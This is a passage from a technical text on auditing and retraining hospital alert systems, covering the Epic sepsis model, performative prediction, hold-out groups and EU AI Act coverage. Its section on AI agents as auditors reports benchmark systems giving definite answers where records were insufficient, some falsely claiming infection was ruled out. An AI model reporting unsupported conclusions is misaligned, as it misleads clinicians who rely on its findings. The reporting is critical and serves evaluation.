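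The 96 changes would have avoided 278,807 firings, or 9.3%. Two alerts accounted for about 92% of that reduction, one asking staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed and one about unreviewed home medications. Staff would have had 117,519 fewer interruptions from the medication alert, but the researchers estimated that users would still have accepted only about 2% of the remaining ones, about the same share as before.

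These figures are retrospective. The researchers did not apply the suggestions and measure the results, so nobody knows how they would have affected clinicians or patients. The matches with past changes still show that the method can find what human reviewers find, sometimes sooner, since the hospital made 16% of the helpful changes only after 2022.

The method treats ignored alerts as not worth showing, which can be dangerously wrong. When a screening found signs of suicidal thoughts, one Vanderbilt alert prompted staff to assess the patient's safety immediately. Users in a behavioural health consultation department rarely accepted it, so the software generated a suggestion to stop showing it to them. The clinicians who reviewed this suggestion rejected it because a user's department doesn't affect whether the patient is in danger. They thought the staff might need retraining.

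Reviewers at the Mayo Clinic instead blamed the design of a similar alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that nurses there overrode 98% of alerts about suicidal thoughts. The alert responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else, and it offered the nurse no action to take. Neither hospital could have told from the override rate alone whether to retrain the staff or repair the alert.

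The Mayo team had five members, including a doctor, a nurse and two analysts. They screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. An existing panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff then reviewed the worst ones. For four of the eight alerts with steadily high overrides, the panel's explanation was a regulatory requirement, which limits what the hospital can change.

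Another three alerts had suddenly become more troublesome. One warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no errors in its logic and no recent changes to it. The reviewers could see from the log when and where the problem began, but they had to interview people to learn why. Mayo had ended universal masking at about that time. The alert's designers had meant it for infection control administrators, and the bedside nurses who now received it, many of them new, considered it outside their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them.

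Staff sometimes give a reason when they override an alert. In one earlier case, comments such as "patient is already on insulin" led researchers to a logic error that made an alert overlook some insulin doses. Vanderbilt's staff wrote 85,886 comments in a year, too many for its reviewers to read. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) therefore had the language model GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts, and asked two physicians to do the same.

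Five experts rated the summaries out of 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the physicians' summaries. The two sets received almost identical ratings for clarity and accuracy. In the abstract, the researchers also call GPT-4's summaries significantly more useful, but the difference (4.0 against 3.9, *P* = 0.011) doesn't meet their own significance threshold of 0.01.

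Even a good summary of common reasons can leave out the one comment that reveals a malfunction. GPT-4 also read only a random sample of at most 500 comments per alert. A hospital should have a model read all the comments, flag any in which someone reports that the alert was wrong, and link each flagged comment to its decision record.

### The Epic sepsis model

Outside reviewers found a serious fault in the Epic Sepsis Model without seeing its code. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the model, which comes with Epic Systems' medical records software. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 to 20 minutes from 50 variables, including medication orders, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The University of Michigan's hospital had saved the scores in routine use, so the university's researchers "only had to pull the data", according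 to its article *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Their first audit, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It alerted for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic identifying sepsis from billing codes and dating its onset from when clinicians intervened, which trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

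Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. It also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and ignored the tuning hospitals do before using the model. Finding those patients would be a real benefit, but the model alerted in 6,971 hospitalisations, about 38 for each additional patient identified.

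The second audit, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the model's scores reflected clinicians' suspicions. It used data from 77,582 hospitalisations and progressively discarded the later scores. It counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to act.

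| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all patients had sepsis, so an alert before clinicians acted did not indicate whether a patient had it. Doctors usually order a blood culture because they already suspect an infection. If the model's score rises after the order, the rise only reflects that suspicion.

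Part of the fall occurs because the model has less data early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that reliance on orders may account for less than half of the fall. With access to Epic's model, the researchers could have tested this directly by removing the orders and running it again. The hospital in the running example should test its alert's use of lactate in the same way.

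An alert that predicts poorly may still be useful. Becker's Clinical Quality & Infection Control describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which an Epic flag, together with a message to a pharmacist, cut the average time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, says that patients in its study of the alert also had more days alive and out of hospital. In contrast, Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports on 226 emergency patients and says that many alerts came well after the antibiotic order. The randomised study is better evidence of benefit, but much of that benefit may have come from the message to the pharmacist.

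Epic released a second version in August 2022, with a new definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021. That was four months before the first Michigan study came out, so the study may have influenced the work but did not prompt it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 using only scores from before clinicians' first relevant order. This is a large improvement, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. The test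 may also overstate the model's accuracy, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both.

### Comparing groups of patients

An alert can work well on average but poorly for one group. Wong and colleagues compared the new model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences.

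Small numbers make such comparisons difficult in a single hospital. Suppose the alert caught 30 of 50 deteriorating patients who spoke English at home (60%) and 8 of 20 who did not (40%). The 20-point gap has a standard error of 13 points, so it could easily be chance. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the hospital would have to take the gap seriously.

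The statistician would then look for the cause in the inputs. If doctors order fewer lactate tests for patients they cannot easily talk to, those patients will score lower even when they are just as ill, because a missing test result adds no points. Replay would not reveal this, since the software applied the same rule to everyone.

### Tracing one harmful case

For a patient whose heart stopped at 02:40 after the alert made no call at 02:00, the investigator builds a timeline from several independent systems. Here is an invented one:

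| Time | Event | Where the investigator found it |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | Nurse takes a blood sample | Laboratory list |
| 01:35 | Analyser measures a lactate of 4.2 | Laboratory list |
| 02:00 | Alert uses the previous evening's lactate of 1.8, scores 21 and makes no call | Decision record |
| 02:10 | The 4.2 result reaches the alert software | Message log |
| 02:40 | Patient's heart stops | Patient's notes |

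Replay also gives a score of 21, so the software followed its policy. The fault was the 35-minute delay between the analyser and the alert. With the lactate value that the laboratory had already measured, the score would have been 45 and the team would have had 40 minutes' warning.

The investigator should then search the whole log for other slow results. If they all arrive at ten minutes past the hour, the transfer program probably runs only once an hour, and every patient on the ward is at risk. KNKT similarly widened its inquiry when it traced flight 610's faulty sensor to a repair workshop. The investigator cannot tell from the records whether an earlier call would have saved this patient, and should say so in the report to the family.

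### Mandatory reasons for content moderation

Social media platforms provide a test of recorded reasons on a far larger scale. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's post must give a reason, and larger platforms must also send that reason to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Each entry lists the type of restriction, the grounds for it, the relevant dates and whether the platform used automation.

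Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared how much each platform moderated, how quickly it acted and how far it relied on automation. They also checked the statements against the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose.

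The database does not contain the posts, so auditors could not check whether the decisions were right, for example whether a post really broke a platform's rules on hate speech. It also has no record of posts that the platforms left up, so nobody can use it to estimate how much harmful material the platforms missed. Similarly, a hospital that logged only the calls it made could not use the log to estimate how many necessary calls it failed to make.

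### AI agents as auditors

Reading records takes so much time that hospitals will want AI agents to do it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audit cases built from de-identified hospital records. In one type of case, the agent had to decide whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could search the patient's records, run calculations and consult clinical guidelines. It then had to answer yes or no, or report that the data were insufficient or the evidence was medically ambiguous.

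The systems chose the correct answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Clinicians had also listed forbidden shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Counting only correct answers reached without a shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%.

All 16 systems were too ready to give a definite answer. They answered yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the record was insufficient to settle the question, but declined to answer in only 7.3% to 16.5% of cases where it was sufficient.

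One case concerned a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the record could not show whether it was infected. Thirteen systems still gave a definite answer, and seven of them claimed infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed the missing test but answered no anyway. The three systems that correctly said the data were insufficient documented none of the required checks.

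The correct answers came mostly from a majority vote of three AI systems that had the full marking criteria. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 majority answers they reviewed (91%), while two clinicians reviewing the same cases agreed with each other 80% of the time. But the clinicians worked from the AI systems' reports, not from the patient records, so they could have missed the same evidence the AI systems did. GPT-5.5 helped set the answers, graded the agents' methods and ranked first among them, which is a reason to distrust small differences in the ranking.

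Newer models will probably score higher. For now, an agent is a good way to gather evidence for the rule checks and the timeline, and most of the systems cost about two dollars or less per case. A person should check the evidence the agent cites, looking most closely at definite answers about incomplete records. The hospital also needs to log the agent's searches so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent reached a correct finding through its search or by luck.

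### Reporting and follow-up

The audit report should give the number of records examined, the replay mismatches, the rule violations and the cases the auditors could not settle from the records. Each fault needs a named person to fix it and a date for rechecking it. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that this responsibility was often unclear at Mayo once an alert was in use, and recommend giving every alert a permanent owner among the clinical staff.

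Every day, software at Vanderbilt compares each alert's settings with the previous day's and records the differences, so an auditor can check whether a promised change took place. She can then repeat her original search on the records made since. If late laboratory results caused the missed call at 02:00, she should measure the delays again, because an engineer may have fixed the transfer program on only one ward.

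Outside auditors usually have no power to require any of this. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original Epic model.

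## Improving the policy from its own records

Patients and treatments change, so a hospital that has audited its alert will often want to retrain it on a year of decision records. But the alert has already altered the outcomes in those records. If the team rescued most patients with high lactate, a model trained on the records will associate high lactate with fairly low risk and call the team less often for those patients. Retraining that ignores the alert's effect on outcomes is called naive updating.

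### What a retrained score estimates

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to flu vaccination. People get vaccinated because the estimated risk is high, flu becomes rarer, and a new estimate based on the later data could make the vaccine seem unnecessary.

Their causal model divides time into periods. In the first period, staff have no score, so a score ρ₀ based on its records estimates a patient's risk under ordinary care. In the next period, staff see ρ₀ before the outcome occurs and act on it. They may change something the model uses, such as a medication, or something it doesn't. A score based on this period's records therefore estimates

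$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y\mid X,\ \mathrm{do}(\rho_0)\,\right]$$

where *X* stands for the patient's inputs and *Y* is 1 if the patient deteriorates. This is the risk when staff have seen ρ₀ and responded to it. The hospital then replaces ρ₀ with the new score, which removes the very conditions that made the new score accurate.

If the hospital keeps doing this, each new score depends on the one before:

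$$\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e)$$

Here *h*(*z*) is the risk of a patient with given inputs when staff see a score of *z*. Liley and colleagues assume that every score perfectly estimates risk from the latest period's records, and that the mix of patients, their underlying risks and the staff's responses never change. They also assume that risk varies smoothly with the inputs, that interventions vary smoothly with the score, and that a higher score leads to more intervention and so a lower risk. Then *h* decreases as *z* increases, and exactly one score *z*\* satisfies *h*(*z*\*) = *z*\*.

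They proved that if the slope at *z*\* is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle unless the first one happens to equal *z*\*. Instead, they tend towards alternating between two values. The scores do converge if, throughout some range that they enter and then cannot leave,

$$|h'(z)|\le\sqrt{k_1k_3}+\sqrt{k_2k_4}<1$$

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ limit how strongly staff adjust the recorded and unrecorded inputs when the score changes, and *k*₃ and *k*₄ limit how strongly risk depends on those inputs. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

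### Two retraining loops

Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 0.6. On one ward, staff give more care to patients with higher scores, and the resulting risk is 0.6 × (1 − score). On another, staff treat only patients who score above 0.3, and treatment cuts their risk to 0.1.

| Score | Care rises with the score | Treatment above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First, from records without a score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
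| After one retraining | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| After two | 0.456 | 0.60 |
| After three | 0.326 | 0.10 |
| After many | 0.375 | Still alternating |

On the first ward, the slope of *h* is −0.6, so each score is closer to 0.375 than the one before. The final score is accurate in that 37.5% of these patients deteriorate when staff see a score of 0.375. But none of these patients has an untreated risk of 0.375, and a doctor who read the score as untreated risk would badly underestimate the danger of doing nothing. The patients were also better off under the original score, when only 24% of them deteriorated, although that took more of the staff's time.

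Saving staff time does not justify keeping the score that retraining settles on, either. In an example with two equally common types of patient, Liley and colleagues found a different score that used the same total amount of intervention and lowered the rate of bad outcomes from 42.8% to 42.3%. The gain is tiny, but it proves that retraining does not always settle on the best score.

The second ward is more like the hospital's alert, which either calls the team or doesn't. In every other period, the model rates these patients as safe, nobody treats them, and 60% deteriorate. The theorem doesn't cover this case because *h* jumps at 0.3, which violates the smoothness assumptions, and no score satisfies *h*(*z*) = *z*. Liley and colleagues also give a smooth example that never settles, in which risk is extremely sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

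Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. In one simulation, a crude score with only two levels had an average error of 0.124. Logistic regression, a more suitable method, would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had intervened. But when trained on records from after staff had acted on the crude score, it had an error of 0.215 in estimating untreated risk, so a manager who compared the two methods' measured errors would keep the crude score.

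Retraining on the records as they stand is reasonable if nobody acts on the score. Liley and colleagues give the example of a heart surgery score that doctors use to tell patients their prospects, not to decide whether to operate.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when a model can accurately predict outcomes that it influences. It defines a model as performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. The score of 0.375 is stable in this sense.

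Their main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. The constant γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the loss fails either requirement or the sensitivity is too high. For squared error, γ and β can both be 1. The ward where care rises with the score has a sensitivity of 0.6, so retraining converges. The ward with a threshold has no finite sensitivity, because moving a score from just below 0.3 to just above it changes the risk by 0.5.

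*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) derives a weaker condition for cases where outside causes produce some of the change in the data. However, large outside changes move the stable point, so retraining has to keep adjusting to it.

A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which a stable model has close to the lowest possible prediction error, when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest such error. Even the model with the lowest error may not lead to the fewest deteriorations, because a model can predict bad outcomes accurately without preventing them.

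### Retraining and stable signals

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining when a model has a strong influence. Hardt, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, assumes that the average outcome for a patient with inputs *x* is

$$s(x)+b\cdot\text{score}(x)$$

The stable signal *s* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and *b* is the strength of the feedback. For a hospital alert *b* is negative, because higher scores bring more care. For a video site it is positive, because people watch what the site puts in front of them. If the training includes a penalty δ on large scores, the next score is (*s* + *b* × score) / (1 + δ). Repeated retraining then converges whenever |*b*| is less than 1 + δ, and it settles at

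$$\frac{s(x)}{1+\delta-b}$$

If *b* is the same for everyone, each final score is the same multiple of the stable signal, so the model ranks people correctly even though the scores are wrong. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality, and repeated retraining still eventually ranks them by quality.

On the first ward, *s* is 0.6, *b* is −0.6 and there is no penalty, so the formula gives 0.6 / 1.6, or 0.375 again. Hardt also shows how to recover the stable signal from three successive scores, which here are 0.60, 0.24 and 0.456. Dividing the second change by the first gives *b* = 0.216 / −0.36 = −0.6. The stable signal is then 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.60, the true untreated risk.

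This calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the retrainings, which limits its usefulness in a hospital. Suppose the patients' untreated risk rose from 0.60 to 0.66 before the third score. That score would be 0.516, and the calculation would put the untreated risk at 0.70, which is higher than either true value. Hardt acknowledges that changes over time prevent this kind of recovery without further assumptions, and such changes are the usual reason for retraining.

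Rankings can also be wrong if the intervention helps some patients more than others. Suppose patient A's risk is 0.6 − 0.6 × score and patient B's is 0.45 − 0.1 × score, because the team can do little for B. Retraining settles at scores of 0.375 for A and 0.409 for B. The alert would then rank B first, although A is in more danger without treatment and has more to gain from it.

| Work | What it assumes | What retraining does |
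|---|---|---|
| Liley and colleagues | Smooth responses, and more intervention at higher scores | Settles, or alternates between two values |
| Perdomo and colleagues | A suitable loss, and data that respond only mildly to the model | Settles on one stable model |
| Hardt | A stable signal plus a multiple of the score, and a large enough penalty | Settles on a multiple of the stable signal |

These results are consistent. With a slope of −1.5, for example, Liley and colleagues' theorem implies that the scores never settle. Hardt's implies that they do settle with a penalty of 1, because the penalty changes the retraining procedure and reduces the slope to −0.75. The results differ in what counts as success. Hardt's may be enough for a video site that only needs to rank its videos. An alert that calls the team above a fixed level of risk needs correct scores, and none of the three theorems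 covers the jump at its threshold.

### Keeping a hold-out group

The most direct remedy is a hold-out group, a random set of patients for whom the software calculates no score. The hospital trains the next version only on those patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that these patients can still receive every treatment. The new model therefore estimates risk under usual care, not risk without any treatment.

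*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Doctors use a score calculated early in pregnancy to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. A naively updated score could seriously underestimate the danger for women like those who took aspirin because of the earlier score. Women in the hold-out group would get no score at their first scan, and their doctors would decide about aspirin in the usual way.

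A larger hold-out group gives a more accurate model but leaves more patients without a score. For *N* patients in total, with *n* held out, the cost is

$$\ell(n)=k_1n+k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

where *k*₁ is the cost per held-out patient and *k*₂(*n*) is the cost per patient with a score from a model trained on *n* patients. Suppose 4% of patients deteriorate without an alert and 2% would with a perfect one, and a model trained on *n* patients adds 2/*n* to that 2%. Among 10,000 patients, counting this year's hold-out group and next year's patients with the new alert, the numbers who deteriorate are:

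| Held out | Deteriorate in the hold-out group | Deteriorate with the new alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| 500 | 20 | 228 | 248 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 168 | 248 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 102 | 302 |

A model trained on 100 patients is no better than having no alert. The best training set size is 1,000 patients, but any size from 500 to 2,000 leads to at most ten more deteriorations than the best size, so the hospital needs only a rough estimate of how accuracy improves with more data.

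Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that with well-chosen group sizes and update times, the total loss from this approach can grow as slowly as *N*^(2/3), whereas the loss from naive updating, or from never updating, grows at least in proportion to *N*. Their proof assumes that risks drift over time and that a more accurate score prevents more harm. The result strongly supports using this approach in a national screening programme, but it doesn't establish that one small hospital has enough patients to benefit.

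The harm falls on the held-out patients. In the table's best case, 40 of the 1,000 deteriorate, compared with about 22 had they received the new alert, so the ethical limits on withholding calls at random apply here too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives leave everyone with a less accurate score, but they accept that a hold-out group can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

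They also warn that doctors may learn how the score behaves and use that knowledge to treat patients who have no score, which would contaminate the hold-out group. Holding out whole wards with their own staff would reduce this problem. The hospital cannot replace the hold-out group by training on patients whom the alert scored but nobody treated. Staff often leave patients untreated because they look well, so these patients do not represent the ones who needed treatment.

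### Modelling the intervention and using propensities

Liley and colleagues prefer to model the intervention when a hospital can measure patients again afterwards. For example, the team could record heart rate, blood pressure and lactate at the end of each visit, and analysts could relate the outcome to those values instead of the ones that triggered the call. A hospital could also specify the intervention exactly, for example by having staff stop a certain drug whenever predicted risk exceeds 50%, so that analysts know what staff did in response to each score.

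Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that medical decisions are too nuanced to tell how far a score influenced them, even if the record lists every decision. The rapid response alert is a fairly favourable case, because the record shows the call, the team's arrival and the treatment. But a fixed threshold gives every patient with the same score the same decision, so a model of high-scoring patients' untreated risk has to extrapolate from patients with lower scores, and the result can't be checked against the records.

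Randomised calls with logged propensities fill this gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 110 of the 500 high-risk patients deteriorated, so naive updating would train the model to predict a 22% risk for them. If the hospital instead trains only on patients who got no call, weighted by inverse propensity, the model learns the correct untreated risk of 40%.

But only 50 high-risk patients got no call, far too few to train a model with dozens of inputs. If the hospital randomises only patients with borderline scores, it can use the records to adjust its rule near the threshold, but it should not change the rule for higher scores without other evidence.

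### Why accepted alerts are poor labels

Training on the staff's responses can mislabel many alerts. Engineers may be tempted to do it because outcomes are so hard to interpret, counting an accepted alert as correct and an override as a false alarm. Suppose 40 of 100 alerts are for patients who are deteriorating, and nurses accept 30 of these and 20 of the other 60. Then 30 of the 100 labels are wrong, because 20 needless alerts count as correct and 10 necessary ones count as false alarms.

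The 10 rejected calls were probably for patients who did not look ill, for whom an alert can add the most to what a nurse already knows. A model trained on acceptance will learn to stop calling for these patients. Its acceptance rate will rise, and the next records will contain fewer of the calls that could reveal the mistake. Acceptance also depends on how many alerts a nurse has already seen and how persuasive the explanation is. At Vanderbilt, a method based on acceptance suggested hiding a suicide-risk alert from staff who rarely responded to it.

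Adding the outcome does not fix these labels. The team usually treats patients only after accepted calls, so if treatment works, a necessary call is more likely to look correct when a nurse overrode it.

A better method is to have clinicians review a random sample of both kinds of call, using findings from before any treatment and without knowing what the nurse decided. The overrides are still useful as reports of faults.

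### Who loses alerts when a model gains new data

An update can also harm some patients by adding useful information about others. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to models that predict, three hours after arrival, which emergency patients will need admission. They used data from 78,475 visits to one US hospital. One update retrained the model on its old inputs, such as age and vital signs. The other also added laboratory results, which were available within three hours for 83% of visits.

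Each model put the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk on an alert list. The researchers then repeated the test on 100,000 visits to a second hospital. They wrote down their hypotheses before training any model there.

| Share of admitted patients on the list | Retrained on old inputs | With laboratory results | With separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, patients without results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
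| First hospital, all patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Second hospital, patients without results | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Second hospital, all patients | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

Adding laboratory results improved the list overall but dropped most of the admitted patients without results from it. A typical test set at the first hospital included about 889 such patients. The retrained model flagged about 167 of them, while the model with laboratory results flagged only 38. For every patient dropped, the list gained about three admitted patients with results.

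Much of this loss occurred because the model learned that untested patients are usually at lower risk. When the researchers added only whether a patient had been tested, not the results, the share of untested patients the model caught still fell to 9.6%. The model also relied on the results in place of some of the information from older inputs. Its weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, even for patients who had no results to make up for it.

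An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. The new model's average prediction for untested patients was 26.7%, closer to the true admission rate of 22.7% than the retrained model's 33.9%. But it was no better at identifying which of them would need admission, and these patients now had to compete for places with tested patients whose scores had risen.

Keeping the old model's scores for untested patients raised the share caught only to 13.9%, because tested patients still moved ahead of them. Keeping the new scores but setting separate thresholds for tested and untested patients fixed the problem by giving untested patients the same share of alerts as before. At the first hospital, the proportion of alerts that were correct fell only from 85.8% to 85.0%.

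Separate thresholds also preserve any unfairness in the old list. At the first hospital, the retrained model caught 14.2% of admitted Black patients without results. The new model caught 3.9%, and separate thresholds raised this only to 11.7%.

Admission is partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone, so the main result may exaggerate how many truly ill patients the alert stopped catching. The drop at the first hospital was smaller for intensive care or death, which depends more on the patient's condition. A list of the top 5% caught 30.7% of untested patients before the laboratory results were added and 22.7% afterwards. Siddappa and colleagues simulated the updates on past data, so they measured missed alerts, not harm to patients. Even so, a hospital that adds lactate to an alert based on vital signs should check how many deteriorating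 patients without a lactate result the alert still catches.

### Staged release and rollback

An update that passes every test on old records can still fail on the ward. Software companies limit the damage with a canary release, which gives a new version to a small share of users first. If it performs badly, they roll back to the old version.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) built an automatic procedure of this kind in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. It retrains a model only if a detector has found a change, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. It alerts a person and keeps the current model if the detector finds a change but the other conditions are not met.

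A retrained model handles 20% of cases at first, then all of them while the old model runs in the background. The procedure restores the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or if the incoming data look corrupted. After a rollback for corrupted data, it blocks retraining until 200 consecutive clean cases have arrived or a time limit expires. After a rollback for poor accuracy, it can retrain sooner if the old model starts to fail badly.

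Tests on 13 data streams did not support Sadeghian and colleagues' prediction that this procedure would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones. When the penalty for retraining was small, policies that retrained often did best. When it was larger, the procedure beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within limited ranges of the penalty. With the penalty for retraining set equal to that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, the rollbacks worked as designed, but policies that only retrained still did better.

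These scores weight every error equally, which understates the value of caution in a hospital. A canary release that slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worthwhile if it keeps one faulty update from missing deteriorating patients on every ward. The tests also used fixed data, so predictions could not change outcomes. On a real ward, a new alert that prevents deterioration would look inaccurate, as explained earlier.

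The hospital should run a new version of the policy silently first, then release it to a few randomly chosen wards and compare how many patients deteriorate there and elsewhere. A short trial will reveal a crash or far too many calls, but probably not a modest loss of accuracy, because few patients deteriorate in a week. The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as twice the usual number of calls, and keep the old version and its threshold ready to restore.

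### Agents that learn from logged outcomes

An AI agent can change its decisions without retraining by reading records of its past actions and how well they worked. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent uses such records properly. They change one thing in the records at a time and check whether the agent's next decision changes. For example, they swap the scores of two past actions, or move an action and its score together to a different place in the list. An agent that learns from outcomes should respond to the swap but not to the move.

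OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 24 records of earlier attempts to select training data and then chose among four selection strategies. Swapping scores in the records changed about 81% of its decisions, while moving intact records changed none. It always chose the strategy with the best average score in the records.

Because the model relies on the records, errors in them can worsen its decisions. In another test, the model read the results of eight trials, ran three new experiments and submitted a final choice. When the researchers swapped the earlier scores, its average result fell from 0.618 to 0.359, even though it could have learned from its own new experiments. A random search that started from the same false records scored 0.443. In a test of 24 programming bugs, swapped scores changed 60% of the model's first repair choices but only 17% of its final ones, and its average score on hidden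 tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

How software stores the records can also matter. One memory system kept only the records it had received most recently, so restoring the same records in a different order changed what the agent could retrieve in all 64 test cases. A hospital that moves its log to a new database should test whether the order of restoration changes what an agent can retrieve before letting one use the log.

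Xu and colleagues distinguish their audit from off-policy evaluation because the audit does not use propensities to estimate how well a policy would perform. An agent can therefore pass the audit and still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate records. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the raw rates made calls look harmful, so an agent that picks the action with the best average outcome would stop calling the team. The hospital should give the agent the propensity-weighted estimates instead of the raw rates.

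## What law and standards require of safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. The law can separately require whoever makes or runs such a system to log events, disclose reasons and follow outcomes. For the hospital alert, these duties would mean saving an entry for every hourly calculation, telling the nurse or the patient's family why the software did or did not call the team, and checking what happened to the patients. Lawmakers often impose one of these duties without the others, so an organisation can obey every applicable rule and still be unable to account for a decision.

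### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has the broadest logging rules. Its main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The second covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the safety laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A ward alert based on a trained model would usually belong to the second group, because EU law treats such software as a medical device.

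Much safety-critical software is outside these rules. The hospital's original points rule probably is too, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A bank's fraud check is also outside them, since the entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. Cars and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, none of them about logs or explanations. A 2026 amendment moved machinery into Section B as well.

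That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. The rest of the Act kept its general starting date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

| System | Date for the high-risk duties |
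|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

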